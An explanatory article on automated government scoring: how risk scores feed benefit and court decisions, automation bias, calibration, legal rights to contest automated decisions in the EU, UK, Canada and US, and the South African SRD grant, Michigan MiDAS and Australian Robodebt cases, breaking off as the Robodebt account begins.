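# Human review and override of automated government decisions: contesting scores, automation bias and recalibration

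## How a government score becomes a decision, and who can change it

Government agencies use scores to help decide whom to investigate, detain, supervise or pay. A score is a number or category that a system computes about a person or case to estimate a risk, an error or an entitlement. Judges see scores when deciding on bail and sentences, child-protection staff see them when choosing which reports to investigate, and benefit agencies use them to look for fraud. Some of the systems are machine-learning models fitted to large files of past cases, but many are simpler. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and found mostly older statistical formulas that use a few facts, such as age and criminal record.

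Every government scoring system gets some cases wrong. Governments usually address this by letting an official depart from the score, or an appeal body reverse the official. How well this protects people depends on who can change what, and when. This is easiest to see by following one claim from beginning to end.

### One claim, from data to appeal

Dana, an invented claimant, has lost her job and applies for help with the rent on a one-room flat. The agency takes her income and rent from the form and adds what it already holds about the address. One entry is out of date because the previous tenant never reported that he had moved, so the agency's data show two households in one room. Dana could change the result more easily at this stage than at any later one by having the entry corrected, but she does not know that it exists.

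The agency's model uses these data to compute a score of 35 percent, which is meant to be the chance that Dana's claim contains a serious error. (Claims that turn out to contain one are called positive, and the rest negative.) No official has looked at Dana's file yet. At this stage, only the agency's analysts, who choose the data and build the model, can change the score, and any change they make affects every claimant.

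The threshold is the score at which the recommended action changes. Dana's agency pays claims that score below 30 percent. From 30 percent upwards, the recommendation is to withhold payment until the claimant proves her circumstances. Managers can move the threshold without changing the model, and where they set it is a value judgement, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress. Their choice implies how many clean claims they will accept holding in order to stop a bad one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains this trade-off using a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively when the risk is 10 percent or higher accept up to nine needless operations for each one on a real cancer. By the same arithmetic, a 30 percent threshold means accepting up to seven clean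 claims held for every three bad ones, provided that about 30 percent of the claims scored at 30 percent are in fact bad.

Dana's claim scores above the threshold, so the recommendation to withhold payment goes to a reviewer, the official who can accept or change it. The file contains her lease and a letter from the landlord. If the reviewer reads them and pays her, that is an override, an official's decision to depart from the score or recommendation in one case. A policy override follows a rule, such as one that people leaving a refuge always get paid at once. Dana would need a discretionary override, which an official makes on their own judgement and with reasons. If the reviewer leaves the recommendation in place, it becomes an upheld decision. A reviewer may also need someone else's approval to override. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff see a score from 1 to 20 when they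 decide whether to investigate a report of child neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reports that if the score for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, a worker who wants to close the report needs a supervisor's approval.

Suppose Dana's reviewer upholds the recommendation and the agency sends her a notice. The notice changes nothing by itself, but it is her first chance to make an informed response, so what the official writes in it matters a lot. If the official writes only that the agency could not verify her circumstances, she will probably send payslips, which are irrelevant. The official needs to tell her about the second household.

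Dana can then appeal. An appeal is a challenge by the affected person to a decision, inside the agency or before a tribunal or court. She can request an override but cannot make one herself. An appeal obliges someone else to review the decision, and that reviewer may order the agency to pay. Courts occasionally also rule on the use of the score itself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep discretion over how much weight to give them.

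If Dana wins and the agency pays her rent, the next tenant in a flat with a stale address record will still get the same inflated score, the same recommendation and possibly the same letter. An override or successful appeal changes one case, but the scoring stays the same unless someone uses the record of overrides and appeals to change it. To make that possible, the reviewer must write down why they disagreed, an analyst must read the explanation, and someone must have the authority to change the data or the model. Having a person in the process doesn't guarantee any of these steps.

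### With an official, without one, or before one

Dana's agency uses its score for decision support, which means a person considers the score and makes the decision. In a fully automated decision, no person takes part before the result takes effect. Public Law Project's *Explaining algorithms and automation* (2019) illustrates the difference with a parole officer who receives a risk score about an offender and a system that assesses and approves a visa application alone. Because no reviewer can override a fully automated decision when it is made, the affected person has to start the correction. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world and found twelve laws and bills that give people an explicit right to ask for human intervention after a solely automated decision. How much an official must contribute before a decision no longer counts as solely automated is a separate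 legal question.

A score can also be used only to select cases for checking. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used one this way since around 2022, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*. It covers advances, which people can request while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its published record of the tool, requests with a high estimated probability of fraud go to an official, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The official does not see the score or learn that a model produced the referral. The department also mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group.

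Officials can hardly defer to a score they cannot see, and they cannot dispute it either. When they decide to pay, the department's statistics may therefore record an override even though the official did not knowingly overrule the score. The random cases also provide a baseline, because they show what officials find in requests picked at random. By the department's figures, the model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

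The department says a human always intervenes and decides. Yet the same record compares payment delays with those for advances that are "approved automatically", so a human seems to decide only the requests that the model or some other control flags. If so, the other applicants get their money at once, but nobody checks their requests for fraud the model missed. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an analysis of the EU's restrictions on automated decisions, lists five complications for the law, including automation that applies to only some of the people in a process.

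### Deferring too much and too little

Once officials see a score, they may rely on it too much. Automation bias means following a system's advice, or assuming nothing is wrong because it raised no flag, despite available information to the contrary. The idea comes from research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, an official might pay a low-scoring claim even though a payslip in the file shows a second income. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag, as Dana's reviewer did even though the lease was in the file.

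Both errors occurred in the same experiment. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed medicines with the help of software that gave safety alerts. Correct software cut their prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than in a control condition with the alerts switched off. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, though the difference was statistically clear in only one of three conditions. Prescribing is very different from assessing benefit claims, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The effect can therefore be large, but these figures can't be used to estimate its size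 in a given agency.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, rejecting a system's advice even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which named the problem, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human. A reviewer who has dealt with three cases like Dana's in a week may stop taking the flags seriously, including the correct ones. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from France's data protection authority, CNIL, discusses both failures and warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse.

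An agency can learn very little from a count of overrides. A reviewer who changes 2 percent of recommendations may be deferring blindly or may be working with a very accurate score, and one who changes 40 percent may be correcting errors or introducing them. Green reviewed the evidence up to 2022 and concluded that people are generally bad at judging which recommendations to reject. There is still a good reason to let them try. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a formula uses only recorded facts, while a judge can also notice things missing from the data. But fatigue and irrelevant impressions, such as a defendant's demeanour, can also influence the judge.

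### A score can rank well and still mislead

Judging whether a reviewer was right to disagree with a score requires knowing how good the score was, and "good" has two meanings here. Suppose the agency fully checks ten claims, including Dana's, regardless of their scores.

| Claim | Score | What the full check found | Score multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | serious error | 38% |
| B | 85% | no error | 34% |
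| C | 75% | serious error | 30% |
| D | 65% | no error | 26% |
| E | 55% | no error | 22% |
| F | 45% | no error | 18% |
| G (Dana) | 35% | no error | 14% |
| H | 25% | no error | 10% |
| I | 15% | no error | 6% |
| J | 5% | no error | 2% |

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Two positive claims and eight negative ones make 16 pairs. Claim A outranks all eight negative claims and claim C outranks all of them except B, so 15 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 0.94. Real scores rarely come near this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial risk tools with values between 0.64 and 0.73.

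A score is calibrated when predicted frequencies match actual ones, so about 30 percent of cases with a score of 30 percent should turn out positive. The score here is badly calibrated, since the ten percentages add up to five expected errors and the check found two. With the threshold at 30 percent, the agency holds seven claims to catch the two with errors. The AUC does not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues show this with their tumour model. Dividing every probability by 100 makes even a woman at extreme risk seem safe, but the AUC stays the same.

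*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20 percent, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. An agency that chose the score with the higher AUC would therefore have bought the one that overestimated risk. In criminal justice, buyers often could not make this comparison, because very few validation studies in that field report calibration.

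### Changing the score itself

Recalibration adjusts scores so that they match outcomes. The last column of the table shows a crude version, which multiplies each score by 0.4 so that the ten percentages add up to 200 percent, matching the two errors found. The order of the claims and the AUC stay the same, but at the same 30 percent threshold the agency now holds three claims instead of seven and still catches both claims with errors. Dana's score falls to 14 percent, so she gets her rent without a review. Ten claims are far too few to justify this change. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a precise calibration curve. If one claim in a hundred contains a serious error, finding 200 positive cases means checking about 20,000 randomly chosen claims.

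Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so claim B still ranks above claim C, even though only C had a problem. To correct the order, the agency has to retrain the model by fitting it again on new data, so that the facts in the file carry different weights. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that gave estimates that were too high and too extreme when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Refitting the model improved its calibration. One repair is not enough, because populations and policies change, and a score that fitted last year's claimants can fit this year's less well.

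Retraining depends on labels, the recorded answers for past cases from which a model learns. In government, the recorded answer is often just what an official decided. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model, counts a referral as correct if the official then refused payment. It found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials refused the two groups at equal rates after referral. The model also referred some age groups more often, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct. DWP announced that it would retrain the model.

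Here an agency uses its officials' disagreements to change a score. The weakness is that the model is judged against officials' decisions, so it looks right when officials wrongly refuse honest people. For cases that nobody checks, there is no outcome to compare with the score. This is a form of what statisticians call selective labels, where an outcome is seen only for cases that were decided in a certain way.

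Whether human review corrects anything depends on three things, and getting one right does not guarantee the others. The first is whether people can contest a score, that is, whether someone like Dana learns early enough that hers is based on an outdated address. The second is whether officials defer too much to the scores. The third is whether officials' overrides are used to improve later scores or correct only the case at hand.

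## The legal right to contest an automated decision

In most legal systems, Dana can challenge the decision about her rent like any other official decision, even if a computer helped make it. Legislators and judges have added rights for people in her position, such as the right to know that an automated system was involved or to have a person review the case. But some of these rights don't apply if an official took part in the decision, so an adviser has to find out how it was made before relying on them.

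The adviser should begin by working out which rules bind the agency. In late November 2026, the main ones stood as follows.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Do they still apply if an official decides? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Public bodies and companies in the EU | Only if the official's part is a formality | In force; legislators are discussing changes |
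| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | Users of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Yes | Tied to high-risk rules that start on 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Public bodies and companies in the UK | Only if the official's part is not "meaningful" | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Canadian federal departments | Yes | In effect since April 2019, with later revisions |
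| US Constitution, as applied in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) | US agencies that stop welfare payments | Yes | In force |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Yes | Issued in April 2025, with a year to comply |

Police, prisons and probation services in the EU and the UK mostly work under separate data protection laws with their own provisions on automated decisions, so an adviser to a prisoner should start with those provisions.

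### Find out whether a score was involved

In its letter, the agency tells Dana only that it could not verify her circumstances. Under the GDPR, an agency that makes fully automated decisions must tell people so when it obtains their data, and again whenever they ask. It can meet the first duty with a paragraph in a privacy notice, so people usually learn more by asking. The agency has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex.

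Dana should ask whether a system scored her claim, which data it used and what the official did with the result. She should also ask for a copy of all the personal data the agency holds about her, which she can get even if a person made the decision. The copy may show the second household, and that may be all she needs to contest the decision.

This route could narrow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would give organisations more grounds to refuse such requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past disputes between workers and companies. The researchers concluded that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. A benefit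 agency might make the same objection to someone preparing an appeal.

The AI Act goes further than the GDPR on notice. Under Article 26(11), an agency has to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty is not yet in effect. According to Digital Policy Alert, EU legislators set new starting dates for it when they amended the Act this year.

Canadian departments must give notice before a decision, with stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. In the United States, a welfare agency must explain why it is stopping a payment, but *Goldberg* does not require it to mention a score. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. The memorandum that replaced it, M-25-21, dropped the requirement.

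### Establish who really decided

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Withholding rent support clearly has such effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the provision as a prohibition, although it reads like a right that someone must claim, so an agency can break the law even if nobody objects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A government agency will usually rely on the last exception, and the authorising law must contain safeguards.

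Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official's click counts as a human decision, the article no longer applies, and neither does the agency's duty to explain the system's logic. An agency that finds these safeguards inconvenient therefore has a reason to add a token human approval. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines they revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They also wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the CJEU has relied on them.

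The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this problem in a 2023 ruling on the taxi platform Uber. Uber's systems had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had deactivated their accounts. Uber maintained that employees had made the decisions, but the court found that it had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic. Uber had to prove that its staff had done something useful, which is fair because only the company knew what they had done.

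The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a different way of avoiding Article 22. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the decisions.

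The CJEU disagreed. The German court that had referred the case found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that the score therefore played a determining role and that computing it was itself a decision under Article 22. On SCHUFA's reading, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ its reasons for the score, and the bank, which might have had to, did not know them.

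A city that stops benefits because of a score from a national fraud unit is in much the same position as the bank. The outcome depends on how heavily the city relies on the score. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took the bank's reliance on the score from the referring court's description, so an adviser who wants to use the ruling needs evidence of the city's reliance. The override rate is an obvious source. If officials reject only one recommendation in 200, the score is probably deciding the cases, however accurate it is.

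It is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency like Dana's, which both computes the score and acts on it. The CJEU stressed the gap in protection that arises when one organisation computes a score and another acts on it. Dana's adviser can use the court's reasoning, but should also argue directly that the official's involvement was a formality.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but Article 22A, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as by producing a fraud score. An agency should therefore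 find it harder to show meaningful human involvement the more closely its decision follows the score.

Article 22D also lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act. UK organisations may now generally make fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter rules apply mainly when they use sensitive data, such as the health records in a disability benefit claim.

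Even a well-drafted test assumes that the official can do the job. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that laws that rely on human involvement may be inadequate where reviewers lack the training, time or context to evaluate a system's output. They also examine systems that hide the score from the official when the model's uncertainty is high. An official can then decide one person's claim without a score and another person's similar claim with one. Only the second person could plausibly complain of an automated decision, and neither is likely to know whether the official saw a score.

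For now, the EU's Article 22 is unchanged. The Commission proposed rewriting it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn the prohibition into a conditional permission. Member states appear to have resisted. In April 2026 the government chairing their talks circulated a compromise that, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), preserves the prohibition and its limited exceptions. It also clarified that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That clarification should make little difference to benefit claims.

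The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists the position's main points without mentioning Article 22, and notes that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position.

### Get reasons the person can answer

If the decision was solely automated, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied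 suggested that her credit was good, so it did not explain the refusal.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that she had to be able to understand which of her data had been used in the decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

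That would suit Dana well. The agency could tell her that if its records had shown one household at her address, her score would have been below 30 percent and the agency would have paid her. She would then know to send the lease. The explanation would be less useful to an expert testing whether the model works well, because knowing why a score is high isn't enough to show that the model gives old address records too much weight.

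If a company or agency objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to get that ruling enforced when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025. Someone whose rent is due cannot wait that long, so an adviser should file the ordinary appeal at the same time as seeking the explanation.

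Article 86 of the AI Act will help people whose cases were decided by an official. If an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, along with many used in policing, migration and the courts. Article 86 provides only an explanation and does not oblige the agency to reconsider its decision. It also does not cover simple formulas that fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

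An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for systems on this list to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it relies on the postponed chapter for its definition of high-risk systems. There is no harm in asking for an explanation now, but an adviser should not count on getting one under the Act before December 2027.

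American courts have accepted much weaker protections. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Its maker kept the weighting of the factors secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how much an error in his data had affected the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim because he could check and correct the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required that judges receive written warnings about such scores, including one about the secrecy.

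### Get a person, a hearing and a new decision

Once a person has the reasons for a decision, they can ask someone to review it. Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision. By its text, it covers decisions based on contract or consent but not those authorised by law, which include most government decisions. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide the same minimum safeguards. In the UK, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires similar safeguards for all significant decisions that are solely automated, and also requires that the person receive information about the decision.

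Neither law obliges the agency to keep paying in the meantime, and neither specifies what the second official must do. The 2018 guidelines recommend a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including any new information from the affected person. New information is important because a review of the same file will probably produce the same answer, as applicants for a South African relief grant found when they could not submit new evidence on appeal.

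Canada's directive sets out when departments must involve a person in automated decisions. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns it to one of four impact levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department must also explain decisions to the people they affect and tell them how to challenge those decisions. The directive relies on existing appeals and does not create a new one. Because it is a government policy, not a statute, a person who goes to court would normally challenge the decision itself and cite the directive in support.

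Similarly, an affected person cannot simply sue to enforce M-25-21, an instruction from the White House budget office to federal agencies. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. The deadline for adopting these practices was April 2026, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. A December 2025 memorandum from the budget office, M-26-04, sets conditions for buying language models and does not replace these practices.

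States make most American benefit decisions, and the memorandum does not bind them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building their own rules for public-sector AI, including duties of human review. He warns that such rules may equate the presence of a human with human judgement, particularly where officials are under pressure to work quickly.

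### One click under two laws

Suppose instead that Dana has been receiving rent support for a year. The agency now rescores every claim, and hers comes out at 35 percent because of the same outdated address record. The recommendation is to stop paying. A clerk with several hundred cases in the queue spends fifteen seconds on hers and clicks "confirm" without looking at the lease, and her payments stop on Friday.

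If Dana lives in the EU, the first dispute will be over whether the clerk made the decision. The agency will tell her that he did, and that Article 22 of the GDPR therefore does not apply. If nobody challenges this, she can still see her data, ask the agency to correct it and use the ordinary appeal. She cannot insist on an explanation of the score or on the GDPR's right to human intervention, because officially a human has already decided her case.

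Her adviser should therefore ask what the clerk did. Useful evidence includes the time spent on each case, whether the system recorded the clerk opening the lease, and whether clerks need a supervisor's approval to reject a recommendation. If the click was a formality, the decision was solely automated, which is unlawful unless a law authorised it and provided safeguards. If there is such a law, Dana can get the explanation and have an official read her lease. But it may take months to establish all this, and whether she receives any money in the meantime depends on national law.

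If Dana lives in the United States and the payment is welfare that she needs to live on, the clerk hardly matters, because she has a right to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court held that a state must offer one before it stops such payments. The agency must give Dana timely notice with detailed reasons, so it has to tell her about the second household. She can then appear in person, present evidence and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official must decide based on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and must give reasons. Her payments continue until the official decides. A score of 35 percent is weak evidence that someone else lives in her flat, and the lease and the landlord's letter are much stronger.

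This protection depends on what Dana stands to lose, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an employee click to approve the decision, but it does have limits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. The Court weighed the person's interest and the risk of error against the cost of more procedure, and took into account that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. Dana's position was also weaker when she first applied, because the Court has never clearly settled whether applicants have the same protection as people who already receive a benefit. *Loomis* would not help her much if she asked how the agency had calculated the 35 percent.

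### Whether anyone has to fix the score

None of these rights lets Dana change her score or requires the agency to correct its model because she won, though some provisions come fairly close.

Under the GDPR she can have inaccurate personal data corrected, which can change her score indirectly. If the agency removes the previous tenant from its address records and rescores her claim, her score will fall. The correction may also help the next tenant of the flat, but it doesn't change the model.

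Under the SCHUFA ruling, a law that authorises automated decisions must require the agency to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies. This is the nearest thing to a duty to repair the system. An agency that kept losing appeals over the same fault and did nothing would find it hard to argue that it was minimising errors. But the duty is general, and the CJEU did not connect it to appeals or say how many an agency must lose before it has to act.

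The AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and to take corrective action if a system does not comply with the Act. A wrong decision about one person does not prove that a system fails to comply. Canadian departments already have to monitor the outcomes of their systems, and US federal agencies have to monitor high-impact AI for poor performance and harm. An agency could use successful appeals in its monitoring, but no rule lets a claimant demand that it do so.

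Courts can sometimes order remedies that the legislation doesn't provide. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued over a formula that the state used to set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate their right to due process and ordered the state to fix it. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method. The claimants achieved this by suing as a group over the formula itself, and the ruling took more than four years.

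## Making an appeal able to correct a wrong decision

Dana's right to appeal can help her only if someone reads her lease and has the authority to rely on it instead of the address database. An appeal needs five things to be able to correct her case.

| What an appeal needs | What it would mean for Dana |
|---|---|
| A reason specific enough to answer | The agency's letter says that its records show a second household in her flat |
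| A way to bring in facts the system lacks | She can send her lease online, by post or through an office |
| A decision-maker not bound by the same data | The person deciding the appeal can accept the lease and disregard the address record |
| Workable time limits | She has time to learn of the decision and respond, and the agency has a date by which it must answer |
| Payment in the meantime | If she was already receiving support, the agency keeps paying until the appeal is over |

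Benefit agencies in South Africa, Michigan and Australia have each run a large automated system that lacked some of these. The systems compared records and treated a mismatch as evidence against the person, much as Dana's agency did with her address.

### An appeal that repeated the same checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults under 60 with little or no income. It pays about 8 million people R370 (about US$23) a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online and checks them automatically. It looks for the applicant in government databases, such as those of the tax authority and the unemployment insurance fund, and checks with the bank how much money came into the applicant's account that month. If more than R624 came in, SASSA rejects the application.

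A bank total does not show what the money was for. Lawyers for a group that joined the later court case gave the example, in Daily Maverick, of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral and loses the grant because of them. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people on low incomes who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months. SASSA attributed 71 percent of the rejections to "alternative income source identified", but by their own account only 24 percent of respondents had enough income to be ineligible. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes received her payments through the respondent's account. The survey relied on self-reported income, and its publisher, the Institute for Economic Justice, was suing the government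 over the grant, so the figures are better evidence of how the check fails than of how often it fails.

The reason SASSA gave did not identify a deposit, so people had to guess what they needed to explain. Those who guessed correctly still could not explain it on appeal. The regulations gave them 90 days to appeal online but barred any evidence they had not supplied with the application, and the application form had no place for extra evidence. The person collecting for the funeral therefore had no way to submit the undertaker's invoice.

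An independent tribunal decided the appeals, but according to Howson and colleagues, the process only repeated the same bank and database checks. Even impartial tribunal members could therefore reach the same wrong answer. The tribunal also received too many appeals to hold a hearing for each one. In a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, the government said that the tribunal had received 3.6 million appeals about four months of the grant in 2022, compared with 2,591 recent appeals about all other grants. SASSA could have reduced the number of appeals by telling applicants which deposit was the problem and letting them explain it before rejecting them.

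When the case reached the High Court in Pretoria, the government conceded that the appeal was too narrow. The Treasury argued that a broader appeal could correct the bank check's mistakes. Judge Leonard Twala, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), answered that applicants would have to wait far too long for one. He declared the rules allowing the bank and database checks unconstitutional and held that only regular income counts. He also deleted the word "not" from the rule on evidence, so people may submit new material on appeal.

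All parties accepted that the government's databases were out of date. The government wanted applicants to correct their own entries, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices as well as online. But nobody had asked him to change the rule that people must appeal online, and he left it in place. Under his order, someone without a phone could apply in person but would still have to appeal online if rejected.

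The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. allAfrica's *South Africa* reports that judges at the hearing questioned whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online. Counsel for SASSA pointed to free call centres and self-help kiosks, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access*. Some people Howson and colleagues interviewed had called SASSA and got no answer. The Treasury warned that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year, but that estimate assumes a higher grant and a higher income limit, so it does not measure the cost of reading evidence on appeal.

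Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled on 25 November. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends an order like Twala's, so rejected applicants cannot yet rely on it.

### Deadlines that passed before people knew

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find benefit fraud. MiDAS compared the earnings claimants had reported with those employers had reported, including for claims several years old. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using when the benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case.

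Claimants then had 30 days to challenge the finding. The agency demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take wages and tax refunds to collect it. Some people first learned of the accusation when their tax refund disappeared, after the deadline had passed. To avoid this, an agency can start the appeal period on the day the person learns of the decision, or accept late appeals from people who never saw the notice.

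MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93 percent, which comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made with no human involvement. The agency reversed 20,965 of them. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, wrongly attributes the figure to an audit of the system's flags. A fuller review, completed in 2017, found that 85 percent of 40,195 such findings were wrong. Officials had played some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44 percent were wrong. The officials may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how much they helped. A finding counted as wrong if the agency could not uphold the accusation of fraud, but the agency may still have overpaid some of these people by mistake.

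The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, and by August 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. In 2022, seven years after the last of those findings, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people whose money the agency had seized to claim damages, and later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million.

If an agency collects money before hearing an appeal, the person bears the cost of a mistake until someone corrects it, and some people cannot wait that long. The Contrarian describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits after missing an appointment because she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. But if the agency pays during an appeal, it may never recover the money from people who lose. It can limit that loss by deciding appeals quickly, which also helps the people who win.

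### Rulings that did not stop the scheme

In Australia, people challenged the Robodebt scheme at a tribunal that could hear new evidence and reject the government's method. People won cases there, but the scheme continued.

From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the annual incomes held by the tax office with the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had reported. If the two did not match, it could spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed on benefits. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they truthfully reported no income. The department would then claim that it had overpaid them.

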